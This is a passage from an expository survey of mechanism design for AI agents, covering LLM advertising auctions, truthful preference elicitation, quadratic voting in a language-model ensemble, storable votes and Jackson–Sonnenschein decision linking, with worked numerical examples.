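Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b, a small open model, on 50 questions with two invented advertisers each, and ran each question 25 times. When the prompt included descriptions of the advertisers, four candidate replies came closer to the ideal solution than 20 did without descriptions, and 20 nearly matched the researchers' estimate of what the ideal solution would achieve. Without descriptions, the candidates hardly ever mentioned a brand, so the advertisers had little to choose between.

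On one graphics processor, one reply took 12.0 seconds to generate, ten took 30.5 and twenty took 60.5. A company could generate the replies in parallel to shorten the wait, but this would not reduce the total computation.

The last part of the payment formula compares the result with what would happen if the advertiser reported zero. The correlation between what an advertiser gained from the auction and the reward it received was 0.8 with this adjustment and 0.4 without it. Without the adjustment, a company that sells something irrelevant to the question could gain as much from taking part as a relevant one.

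The experiments calculated every reward from the advertisers' models, and no agent tried to manipulate the auction. The results are good evidence that a short list of candidates can be enough, but only the proof supports the claim that agents will be honest.

### Cheaper and coarser auctions

Both designs run a model many times for each answer. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one model to carry out the auction in a single run per reply. The model reads the user's question, the advertisements and the bids, and is trained to write replies that balance the advertisers' value against closeness to its original behaviour. It did better than earlier mechanisms in a simulation where language models judged the replies.

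The saving comes at the expense of honesty. A truthful payment would depend on what the model would have written at every lower bid, which is too expensive to calculate. Advertisers instead pay their bid times the expected number of clicks, so they have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. Zhao and colleagues show that in equilibrium an advertiser bids below its value by

β × (expected clicks)/(variance of clicks across replies),

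where β is the weight on staying close to the original model. If β is 1 and half of the replies contain an advertisement that users always click, the expected number of clicks is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. An advertiser that values a click at 10 then bids 8. The result differs for advertisers that want as much value as possible while earning a fixed return on what they spend. They do best to bid their value divided by that return.

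*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to VCG with a much shorter list of options. Every hour or day, the platform tests different settings for how strongly each advertiser may influence replies, from 0 to some maximum. It runs these tests on sample questions, often judging only the first part of a reply to save money, and uses the best setting until the next round. Because the tests only estimate how well each setting works, honesty is only approximately optimal for advertisers, and the possible gain from lying depends on the size of the errors.

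*Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the idea from text to generated images that several advertisers share.

### What a bidder must know about its own utility

The token auction requires the least from bidders. An advertiser needs only a model that writes the way the advertiser wants and a single price it will pay per token. It never has to value a complete text, but few companies know what a token is worth to them.

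MOSAIC needs a reward for every candidate reply. Soumalias and colleagues calculate it by dividing the reply's probability under the advertiser's model by its probability under the reference model, then taking the natural logarithm. A reply that is 7.4 times as likely under the advertiser's model has a reward of 2. This brings back the arbitrary multiplier, because the same model could result from training with large rewards and a strong pull toward the reference model, or with small rewards and a weak pull. The model's probabilities therefore determine the rewards only up to that multiplier and an added constant that can differ between questions. The experiments set the multiplier to 1 for every advertiser. In a real auction, each advertiser would have to work out how much money one unit of reward is worth to it, because MOSAIC makes it optimal to report that value honestly but can't determine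 what it is.

Liu and colleagues propose using a language model, trained on data from each advertiser's marketing team, to estimate that advertiser's values. The payments reward accurate estimates if the advertiser knows how to check their accuracy.

### Truthful comparisons

Agents that can't put a value on an option may still be able to say which of two options they prefer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines such comparisons with VCG payments. Its example is an electricity market in which a grid operator pays households to change their heating or cooling. Households find it hard to put a dollar value on the discomfort this causes them.

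The planner asks each household to compare pairs of options, and assumes that it prefers option a to option b with probability

1/(1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))),

where u is the household's utility. A gap of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of choosing the better option, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. How often the household chooses each option thus shows the size of the gap as well as its direction. The planner also assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features, such as the square of the energy change in each room. It picks the most informative pairs to ask about, finds the weights that best fit the answers, and applies VCG to the estimated costs.

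Under these assumptions, a household that answers dishonestly will, with high probability, gain no more than the error in the estimates. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, one household answered as if its cost weights were higher or lower than they were. The true weights were between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the household's largest gain in any run, with losses as negative numbers.

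| Change to the weights | Paid its estimated cost | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| +0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| +0.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Households clearly gain by overstating their costs when they are paid their estimated cost, but overstating makes little difference under VCG. The simulation included only these four ways of lying, but the proof covers any set of answers.

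As with the Moral Machine visitors, a household that answers very consistently will seem to have stronger preferences than one that wavers. Landolt and colleagues mostly assume that the planner knows how consistent each household is. When the planner doesn't know this, they suggest offering each household a choice between two identical options, one of which comes with an extra dollar. If one household takes the extra dollar 73 percent of the time, a household that is half as consistent takes it only 62 percent of the time, and the planner can use this difference to express both households' preferences in dollars.

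This works less well for software. A program that always takes the extra dollar and always picks its favourite option makes no errors for the planner to learn from, so its answers show only how it ranks the options. The planner would have to attach different payments to two options and find the amount at which the program switches from one to the other.

### Readers and rivals who do not bid

The person who reads the text takes no part in the token auction. Some advertisements in its demonstrations offered 20 percent off all flights or a week at the resort for $1,000, although the prompts mentioned no discounts or prices. A reader who believed these offers would be worse off, but the auction would not charge the advertisers for that harm.

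MOSAIC represents readers through the reference model, and the platform decides how much that model counts by setting τ. In the example with two replies, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of the promotional reply from 65 to 40 percent and the advertiser's payment from 0.47 to 0.22. A platform that depends on these payments may therefore prefer to give readers less weight. Soumalias and colleagues measured a reply's usefulness to the reader by how likely the reference model was to write it. By this measure, replies became more useful with more candidates but remained less useful than the reference model's own. No human readers judged the results.

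Liu and colleagues add the user's satisfaction, as estimated by another language model, to the total. In their example, a user at a food court asks for something spicy. With a low setting, the reply names two restaurants, Thai Spice Garden and Sichuan Gourmet. With a high setting for Thai Spice Garden, the reply calls it the best choice, warns the user not to skip it and leaves out Sichuan Gourmet. The user's estimated annoyance counts against the high setting, but the user can't correct the estimate.

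A business that stays out of the auction can also lose, because the reply may promote its competitors. In the food court, Sichuan Gourmet would have to pay to keep a mention it might have had for free in an answer without advertising.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also combines several agents' preferences token by token, but uses fairness criteria from voting theory instead of bids and payments. Participants don't need money to influence the text, but without a charge they may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

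## Quadratic voting in theory and in a language-model ensemble

In quadratic voting, agents buy votes, and each agent pays the square of the number it buys, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Like the Clarke tax, this makes overstating a preference expensive, but each agent's payment can be calculated without working out what the result would have been if that agent had not voted. A 2026 ensemble of language models uses the name and the square root, but its models don't pay for their votes.

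### Why the price is a square

Suppose an agent gains u if its side wins, measured in the money it pays for votes, and believes that each vote raises its side's chance of winning by p. If it buys v votes, its expected gain is

p·u·v − v².

Once an agent has bought v votes, buying slightly more gains it p·u per additional vote and costs it 2v per additional vote. The agent should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens at v = p·u/2. An agent that cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, each option's vote total is proportional to its total utility, so the option with the higher total utility wins.

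In the opening three-agent example, agent 1 gains 10 if A wins, and agents 2 and 3 gain 4 each if B wins. With p = 0.2, they buy 1, 0.4 and 0.4 votes, so A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. If agent 2 bought a whole vote instead, its expected benefit would rise from 0.32 to 0.80, but its cost would rise from 0.16 to 1.

Other prices give different results:

| Price of v votes | Agent 1 buys | Agents 2 and 3 each buy | Winner |
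|---|---|---|---|
| v | As many as it can afford | 0 | A |
| v^1.5 | 1.78 | 0.28 | A, by 1.78 to 0.57 |
| v² | 1.00 | 0.40 | A, by 1.00 to 0.80 |
| v³ | 0.82 | 0.52 | B, by 1.03 to 0.82 |

At a price of 1 per vote, every vote is worth 2 to agent 1 and 0.8 to each of the others. Agent 1 therefore buys without limit and the others buy nothing, for the same reason that voters in large elections do best to give extreme scores. If v votes cost v^1.5, it takes seven agents like agent 2 to outvote agent 1, although three of them together have more at stake than agent 1. If v votes cost v³, the agents buy too similar numbers of votes, and B wins despite its lower total utility. Still steeper prices bring the result closer to a simple majority vote. The cost of the next vote rises in proportion to the votes already bought only when v votes cost v².

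The argument depends on all the agents having the same p. If agent 1 thought each vote raised its chances by only 0.1, it would buy half a vote and B would win.

### What Lalley and Weyl prove

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) examined whether voters would have the same p. In their model, a large group chooses between two options, and how much each voter cares is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each voter knows its own value and the distribution, but not the others' values. A very narrow win counts as a partial win. They prove that in equilibrium the loss from choosing the wrong option, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

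They also show that the simple derivation is not quite right, because p varies between voters. If the distribution favours neither side on average, p is nearly equal for all voters and votes are nearly proportional to values. The number of votes a typical voter buys shrinks with the fourth root of the group's size, so it halves when the group is 16 times larger.

If one side is stronger on average, its supporters each buy very few votes, and their total lead stays about the same however large the group is. If that lead is 3 votes, a voter on the other side who would gain more than 9 from reversing the outcome can buy just over 3 votes and win alone. Lalley and Weyl call such voters extremists. When even a small lead counts as a full win, every equilibrium allows for extremists, but the chance that the group contains one falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. The result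 therefore still holds even though the assumption of a shared p fails.

This is much less reassuring for a committee than for an electorate. In the example with three agents, suppose agent 2 knows what the others will buy. It can buy 0.7 votes instead of 0.4, pay 0.49 instead of 0.16, and turn a certain loss into a gain of 4. Agent 1 would then have reason to buy more as well. With so few voters, each one's best purchase depends heavily on its guess about what the others will buy.

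This dependence is also why quadratic voting can return all the money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that divides each agent's payment equally among the other agents. An agent's refund comes only from what others paid, so the refund doesn't affect how many votes the agent should buy. Green and Laffont's impossibility result doesn't apply, because quadratic voting is not strategy-proof and chooses the highest total only approximately.

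### Credits instead of money

As under the Clarke tax, richer owners have more influence. Quadratic pricing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since an owner who spends 100 times as much gets ten times the votes. A common alternative is to give every agent the same number of credits to spend across several issues. Georgescu and colleagues define such a system, in which the squares of an agent's votes may total at most its budget B, and credits have no value outside the vote.

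If p is the same on every issue, an agent with a utility gap of u_k on issue k does best to cast

v_k = √B × u_k/√(u₁² + u₂² + …)

votes on it. With 100 credits, an agent that values two issues at 6 and 8 casts 6 votes on one and 8 on the other, at a cost of 36 + 64. An agent that values them at 60 and 80 casts exactly the same votes. Credits therefore show which issues an agent cares about most, but they can't show that it cares more than another agent does. The budget acts as a normalization rule, which scales every agent's list of votes to the same length. If there is only one yes-or-no issue, every agent spends everything on it, and the result is a majority vote.

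Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for voting with money also hold for voting with credits in large groups, because voters would spend so little money that any budget would be enough. This argument seems hasty, because voters spend little when they could use the money elsewhere, and an unspent credit is worthless under this definition.

Credits can still encourage people to spread their votes. In April 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set priorities among 107 possible bills. Each member had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five on each of four. If each token had been one vote, spreading them would not have increased a member's total votes. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes, and no member spent all their tokens on a single bill. The trial shows that legislators will use the system as intended, but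 without an independent measure of how much they cared about each bill, it can't show whether the ranking was accurate.

### An ensemble that scores its own answers

Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026), in *Mixture-of-Models*, use what they call quadratic voting to combine language models. In the version of October 30, 2026, three models work on a question over several rounds, each of which goes as follows:

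1. Each model writes an answer.
2. Each model gives the other two answers a score from 0 to 100. It can't score its own, and it sees the other models under invented names.
3. If a model's scores add up to more than 100, the program scales them down to a total of 100.
4. The program divides each score by 100 and takes the square root.
5. The answer with the highest average is the group's current choice. The models then see the votes and can read one another's criticisms before the next round.

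One of the recorded questions came from a mathematics competition and had the answer 49. The votes in the first round were:

| Author of the answer | Answer | Vote from GPT-OSS-20B | Vote from Qwen3-8B | Vote from Gemma-3-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49 | | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49 | 0.93 | | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 0.37 | 0.00 | | 0.18 |

Gemma split its points equally, so each rival got 50 points and a vote of √0.5, or 0.71. Both other models pointed out that Gemma had dropped a factor of 3, and in the next round it changed its answer to 49.

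Pecerskis and Smirnovs tested the system on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, and on the hard subset of LiveCodeBench, which has 344 programming problems. They used the three small models above on both benchmarks and three larger ones (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek-V3.1) on AIME only.

| Test | Average member alone | Best member alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, small models | 53.9% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
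| AIME 2025, larger models | 73.3% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench hard, small models | 40.8% | 52.9% | 71.2% |

The ensemble beat its best member every time, which is the comparison that matters to someone who could use that model alone. On AIME, it beat its best member by 6 to 9 percentage points and its average member by 17 to 26.

The large gain on LiveCodeBench is partly due to a weak baseline. Qwen3-8B returned no answer to 204 of the 344 problems when it worked alone, and each of these counted as wrong. Inside the ensemble, its first-round programs passed 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent alone. Using the higher figure would raise the members' average score from 40.8 to about 47.6 percent. The ensemble would still be far ahead. Later rounds also helped, raising its accuracy from 61.9 percent in the first round to 71.2 percent when it stopped.

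The ensemble also did much more work than a single model, averaging 2.7 to 3.8 rounds per question. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B running the same procedure reached 88.9 percent on AIME in their best round, compared with 70.0 percent for one copy answering once. The mixed group of larger models reached 91.1 percent in its best round. For these models, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from repeated attempts and criticism, and little from combining different models.

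Among the small models, the mixed group reached 82.5 percent and three copies of Qwen3-8B reached 72.4 percent. But the mixed group included GPT-OSS-20B, which was better at these problems than Qwen3-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of variety.

### What the square root contributes

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the voting rule from that of the rest of the design. Pecerskis and Smirnovs tried to do so in one further test by removing what they call the quadratic voting budget. The small models' score in their best round on AIME fell from 82.5 to 78.3 percent.

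It is unclear what the test removed. The paper's text refers to the equation for the square root, while the graph's caption refers to the vote budget, the rule that scales scores down to 100. The difference is also small. The small models made four attempts at each of the 30 problems, so if both versions had 120 attempts, the gap is five answers, which is less than one standard error. Choosing the best round afterwards adds more uncertainty. The test is consistent with either a modest benefit from the square root or no benefit.

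The square root can change which answer wins. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 have written answers A, B and C, and give each other these scores:

| Answer | Scores from the other two models | Average score | Average after square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 and 0 | 40.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 36 and 36 | 36 | 0.60 |
| C | 16 and 16 | 16 | 0.40 |

A has the higher average score, but B wins because taking square roots shrinks high scores more than moderate ones. This protects the group from one model that gives a bad answer a high score, but it also weakens the vote of a model that has correctly found the only good answer.

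The square roots have a clearer use as a measure of agreement. If a model divides 100 points equally between two answers, its votes add up to 1.41 times what they would if it gave all 100 to one answer, though the points add up to 100 either way. Pecerskis and Smirnovs use the vote total to decide when to stop, and it also helped predict which answers were wrong. When they used the larger models' answers for the 32 percent of AIME questions on which the small models agreed least after two rounds, accuracy rose from 80.0 to 87.2 percent. Replacing the same share of answers at random would have given 83.2 percent.

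### Why this is not quadratic voting

The arithmetic matches quadratic voting with credits, since 49 points buy 0.7 of a vote and 100 points buy one vote. But the derivation of quadratic voting assumes that an agent gives up something it values when it buys a vote. In this ensemble, every model gets 100 new points each round and can't use unspent points for anything else. A model that gives an answer 80 points instead of 40 loses nothing unless its scores total more than 100, and even then it only loses some of the weight of its other score.

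The models also can't adjust their scores for the shared budget or the square root, because the published prompts mention neither. The prompts ask for a score that reflects how confident the model is that an answer is correct. A model that is certain both rivals are right will give each of them close to 100, and the program will cut both scores to about 50.

The scores therefore measure confidence, and there is no reason to expect their square root to be the best weight. As confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds weight for a two-way question doubles, while the square root rises only from 0.95 to 0.99.

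Blocking self-votes removes the simplest way to cheat, but a model can also help its own answer by giving rival answers low scores. The prompt states that the model whose answer wins gets the greatest reward, provided the group is right. A model trying only to get its own answer chosen would score both rival answers at zero. It can do this for free, whereas under real quadratic voting an agent has to pay for votes against an option as well as for votes in favour.

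The models did not seem to do this. Their usual mistake was to be too generous. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B endorsed 13 percent of the wrong answers it judged, Qwen3-8B 27 percent and Gemma-3-12B 49 percent. Because of this tendency, Pecerskis and Smirnovs had already told the models to be sceptical and score harshly. They also mentioned rewards for accurate scoring and told the models that they would all fail together if the final answer was wrong. The models' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about agents with a stronger reason to compete.

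### Splitting votes among copies

If a system actually charged for votes this way, an agent could lower the total charge by splitting its votes among copies of itself. This problem matters more for software than for people because software is easier to copy. Ten votes cost one agent 100 credits, but if four copies cast 2.5 votes each, every copy pays 6.25 credits, for a total of 25. In general, n copies can cast v votes for v²/n credits.

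| Copies | Cost of 10 votes | Votes for a total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

An owner who runs 100 copies of an agent, each spending 1 unit of money, gets one vote per unit, as under a linear price. The quadratic price then limits only owners who don't split their spending across copies.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studies this attack in blockchain organizations, where anyone can open many accounts and a program can divide tokens among them. Earlier work had proved that splitting makes square-root voting power roughly linear in the number of tokens held. The paper extends this result to every rule under which more tokens give more votes but each additional token adds less than the one before. A stronger penalty on large holdings doesn't solve the problem. If votes equal the cube root of the tokens, splitting a holding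 equally among four accounts multiplies its votes by about 2.5, compared with 2 under the square root.

Equal credits don't stop an agent from gaining influence by copying itself if every new copy receives its own budget. Four copies with 100 credits each can cast 40 votes on one issue, just as four copies would have four votes in an ordinary election. A ban on self-votes doesn't help either, because two copies of one agent can endorse each other's answers. The three-model ensemble avoids these problems because its operator chooses the members.

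As with the Clarke tax, a designer who knows who owns each agent can charge each owner for all their agents together, in this case by adding up the agents' votes before squaring. The four copies would then together pay 100 again. Reliable ownership records are hard to get when agents come from many companies. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed blockchain standards for AI agents in *Toward Web 4.0*, including several for registering an agent's identity, and found that only two of the 13 agent-specific standards were final. A registered identity also has to reveal common ownership, because otherwise an owner could register every copy separately.

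### Collusion and bribery

Different owners can get the same discount by cooperating. An agent that wants ten votes could pay ten others to cast one each, for a total of 10 instead of 100. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) makes this point about voters who trade in secret, so that the price they pay rises in proportion to the number of votes instead of its square.

Georgescu and colleagues look for agreements that leave no member worse off. Suppose five agents plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, where a minus sign means votes against it. The votes would total 3, and the agents would pay 157 between them. If they cancel their opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3, but they pay only 5.

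Agents on the same side can also trade. In another example, one agent plans to cast 6, 5 and −4 votes on three options, and a second plans 10, 1 and −1. If the first casts 7, 4 and −3 instead and the second casts 9, 2 and −2, every total stays the same, but the first agent's cost falls from 77 to 74 and the second's from 102 to 89. The trade doesn't change the result by itself, but the agents can use what they save to buy more votes.

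Supporters of quadratic voting reply that a conspiracy has to be large to do much harm. Georgescu and colleagues report Weyl's proof of this and give the square root of the number of voters as an example of the size needed, which for California would mean several thousand people. This is a good reply for public elections, but in a group of nine agents the square root is three, and Georgescu and colleagues accept that collusion can be a problem in small groups. Under quadratic voting, colluders at least pay for every vote, whereas under the Clarke tax two colluders can get their way for free.

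Secret ballots make such deals harder to enforce, because nobody can prove how they voted. Secrecy does less to stop copies of one program from colluding, because they can follow the same plan without having to trust each other.

The square root can also make bribery cheaper, as *DAO Decentralization* (2023) shows for online organizations whose members vote with tokens. Suppose one member holds 100 tokens and 100 others hold one each. With one vote per token, a briber needs 101 of the 200 votes. If each member instead gets the square root of their tokens in votes, the large holder has ten votes and the small holders have 100 in total, so the briber needs only 56 small holders. If every token costs the same to bribe, the price falls from that of 101 tokens to that of 56. Small holders who care about the outcome may ask for more, since their votes now have more effect. Those who don't care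 have no reason to raise their price, and the same may be true of agents whose builders gave them no preferences about the decision.

### When all the voters want the same thing

Quadratic voting was designed for voters who want different things, but agents in a group often share a goal, such as finding the right answer, and differ only in what they know. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows that in that case, pricing votes quadratically can do worse than pricing them linearly, because it discourages the best-informed voters from using what they know.

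Their simplest case has two voters who buy whole numbers of votes. Both benefit if the group makes the right choice, and a tie between opposing votes counts as a wrong choice. Suppose voter 1 is right 90 percent of the time, voter 2 is right 60 percent of the time, and the right choice is worth 10 to each. Voter 2 has bought one vote, so voter 1 needs two to overrule it.

| | Linear price | Quadratic price |
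|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's expected gain from overruling | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of two votes | 2 | 4 |
| Voter 1's best choice | Buy two votes | Buy none |

Under the quadratic price, voter 1 stays out and the group is right only 60 percent of the time. Voter 2 has no reason to change anything, because withdrawing its vote would lose it the value of a probably correct choice. Under the linear price, voter 1 overrules voter 2, who then stops buying a useless vote. Voter 1 can then win with a single vote, and the group is right 90 percent of the time.

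The quadratic price makes the bad result stable but doesn't force it. If voter 1 buys a vote first, voter 2 is content to buy none under either price. Benhaim and colleagues show that the quadratic price can also make the bad result stable when a coin flip settles ties. With three equally well-informed voters, neither price does better than giving everyone one free vote.

This finding complicates any attempt to turn the language-model ensemble into real quadratic voting. The models are supposed to share the goal of a correct answer, and the best-informed model has no reason to hold back when voting doesn't use up points it could need later. If points kept their value from one question to the next, a model that knew the answer might save them and let a worse-informed one decide.

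*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) suggests separating knowledge from preferences. Agents first forecast the effects of each option, through a prediction market or a system of bets that rewards accuracy. They then vote with quadratic payments, using the combined forecasts. The paper shows that, with a careful design, the two stages together resist manipulation, including by agents who forecast falsely to help their preferred option win or misstate their preferences to earn more from their forecasts.

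## Equal point budgets spread over many decisions

The models in the ensemble got new points each round, so they had no reason to save them. An agent with one supply of votes for many decisions has a reason to save votes for the decisions it cares about most, and nobody has to pay money.

### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for committees that meet regularly to settle yes-or-no questions. Her model was the European Central Bank's council, which met every month to decide whether to change interest rates. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested a version in which each member has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like. The side with more votes wins, and a coin flip settles ties.

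Suppose three agents always disagree with two others, and each of the five has two bonus votes for two decisions. The table shows what an agent gains if its side wins.

| | Value to each majority agent | Value to each minority agent | Majority's votes | Minority's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Decision 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The minority wins decision 2, and the five agents gain 15 in total. With one vote each, the majority would win both decisions and the agents would gain 12 in total. The agents could not have reached the better result by trading votes, because a majority that wins every decision has nothing to gain from a trade. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) makes this point about a similar case. If decision 2 mattered most to both sides, the majority would win it by 9 to 6.

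The scheme can also go wrong because agents must spend votes on each decision before they know what comes next. Suppose decision 2 turns out to be worth 3 to each majority agent and only 1 to each minority agent. The majority has already used its bonus votes, so the minority still wins by 6 to 3, and the group gains 2 from that decision instead of 9.

Whether storable votes help on average depends on group size. Results in the next table are on a scale where 0 percent means settling every disagreement by a coin flip and 100 percent means always choosing the side with the higher total value. The predictions are for three decisions. The last column shows the average difference between storable and ordinary votes in laboratory sessions with two or three decisions.

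| Voters | Ordinary votes, predicted | Storable votes, predicted | Difference in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 52.6% | +38% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 80.7% | −3% |
| 6 | 80.8% | 86.1% | +4% |

Storable votes help groups of two most, because ordinary voting leaves all their disagreements to a coin flip. Ordinary voting already works well for groups of three, which never tie, and storable votes add the risk that one of the three dominates the last decision just by having votes left. In theory, storable votes do better than ordinary voting once a group is large enough, whether the number of voters is odd or even. Ordinary votes are probably the better choice for a committee of three agents with only a few decisions.

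The voters in the laboratory were students, who received random values between −100 and 100 and earned money for each decision that went their way. Casella and colleagues calculate that the students captured 93 percent of the available gain over ordinary voting, even though they did not find the best strategy. With two voters and two decisions, a voter should cast one vote on the first decision if it is worth less than 50 and all three if it is worth more. Most students cast two votes for intermediate values, but they nearly always cast more votes when more was at stake, which was enough to capture most of the gain. A simple rule of thumb might therefore be enough for software agents too, although the students knew exactly what each decision was worth to them.

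The 2008 study looked at committees like the one in the example, with three members permanently opposed to two. The theory predicts that when the members of each side differ in their priorities, the minority wins 19 percent of decisions and the group does slightly worse overall than with ordinary votes, scoring 71 percent instead of 75 on the same scale. When the members of each side share their priorities, it predicts that the minority wins 25 percent and the group does better than with ordinary votes, scoring 60 percent instead of 53. Casella and colleagues report that their experiments matched the theory.

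### A single bonus vote

*A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) reduces the idea to one bonus vote. A large group votes on several proposals at once, and each voter adds the bonus vote to one of them. If all the proposals are equally likely to matter, voters do best by adding it to the proposal they care about most.

Suppose three proposals are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to a voter. Everyone else's bonus votes make the totals vary more, so a single vote is only 71 percent as likely to change a result as it was before. Two votes together are 141 percent as likely. The voter's influence, weighted by what is at stake, therefore changes from

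0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5

to

0.71 × (0.25 + 0.5) + 1.41 × 0.75 = 1.59,

a gain of 6 percent. The gain disappears if the bonus vote counts as much as four regular votes, because the voter then loses too much influence over the other two proposals. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bonus vote worth less than two regular votes helps for any number of proposals.

This 6 percent is a share of a small amount, because majority voting is barely better than a coin flip in a large group whose two sides care equally on average. The benefit is larger if the group is evenly split but strong preferences are more common on one side, because bonus votes then push the result toward that side while ordinary votes remain close to a tie.

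### Linking decisions

The mechanism in Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) restricts agents more tightly than a point budget does. The designer fixes how often each agent must report each strength of preference, so an agent can choose only which decisions to report strong preferences on.

Suppose two agents disagree about four decisions, and each decision is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to each agent. The group wants the agent with more at stake to win, with a coin flip if the stakes are equal. If there were only one decision, both agents would claim it was worth 2. With four decisions, the designer can require each agent to label two "strong" and two "weak".

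| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, strong | 2, strong | 1, weak | 1, weak |
| Agent 2 | 2, strong | 1, weak | 2, strong | 1, weak |
| Result | Coin flip | Agent 1 wins | Agent 2 wins | Coin flip |

Each agent expects to gain 3.5. With ordinary votes, all four decisions would be coin flips and each agent would expect 3.

Neither agent can gain by moving a label. A strong label raises an agent's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 0 to 50 percent if the other agent's label is strong and from 50 to 100 percent if the other agent's label is weak. It therefore adds 1 to the agent's expected gain on a decision with 2 at stake, but only 0.5 on a decision with 1 at stake.

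The fixed number of labels sometimes forces an agent to lie. If four decisions are worth 2, 2, 2 and 1 to it, it has to label one of the important ones weak. On average, 19 percent of labels are false with four decisions, 10 percent with 16, 5 percent with 64 and 2.5 percent with 256. The share falls because the proportions of important and unimportant decisions even out as decisions accumulate, just as the share of heads does in a long series of coin flips.

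The theorem extends this to any number of agents and strengths of preference. The designer starts with a target rule that says what the group should choose if everyone is honest. The rule must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would give some agent a higher expected utility without lowering another's. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows:

- There is an equilibrium in which agents lie only when the fixed numbers force them to, and the chance that any decision differs from the target approaches zero.
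- Every equilibrium gives each agent close to the utility it would get if everyone were honest.
- An agent that is as honest as possible gets close to that utility whatever the others do.
- The most that any group of agents can gain by colluding approaches zero.

The loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the 2007 paper's definition of approximate honesty, which allowed too few lies. The theorem holds with the corrected definition.

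Protection against collusion is an advantage over the Clarke tax, but with more than two agents it requires an extra check. The program compares the agents' reports with the pattern that independent preferences would produce. If a group's reports depart too far from that pattern, the program replaces them with random ones.

The assumptions are demanding. All the decisions must be copies of the same problem, and each agent's preferences must be independent across decisions and of the other agents' preferences. The designer must also know how often each agent has each strength of preference. If an agent has a strong preference on one decision in ten but must label half of the decisions strong, four in every ten of its labels will be false. When decisions come one after another, the agents must be patient, or they may use up their strong labels early.

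An agent that can add items to the agenda can also cheat by proposing trivial decisions, using its weak labels on those, and keeping its strong labels for everything else.

Linking can help even with few decisions. If values are spread evenly, it amounts to ranking the decisions and giving each decision more extra votes than the one ranked below it. Casella and Gelman calculate that this gains 8 percent with three decisions and 11 percent with five. By the same measure, a single bonus vote gains 6 percent with three decisions. As the number of decisions grows, the gain from linking approaches 15 percent, while the gain from a single bonus vote falls to 1 percent with 50 decisions.

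### A common scale by decree

Equal budgets act as a normalization rule, as credits do in quadratic voting, and Casella and colleagues say so. In their calculations, they assume that every voter's intensities follow the same distribution, and they suggest each voter's average intensity over all the decisions that might come up as the natural unit. They add that giving voters different distributions would mean taking a position on who cares more.

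The labels can't show that one agent cares more than the other about every decision. In the linking example, they achieve the highest possible expected total, which is 7. Now suppose all four decisions matter ten times as much to agent 1, so that they are worth 20, 20, 10 and 10 to it. Agent 1 still has only two strong labels and puts them on the same decisions, so the results stay the same. The two agents' expected total is now 38.5, but it would be 60 if agent 1 won every decision.

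If the tens only reflect a different unit, the group has lost nothing, but a designer may have other evidence that they reflect stronger preferences. If an ambulance dispatcher and a program that orders stationery share a computer, for example, equal budgets would be a mistake. Linking also works with unequal weights, because the designer can choose a target rule that counts the dispatcher's preferences ten times as much. The theorem covers both this rule and the equal-weight rule, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

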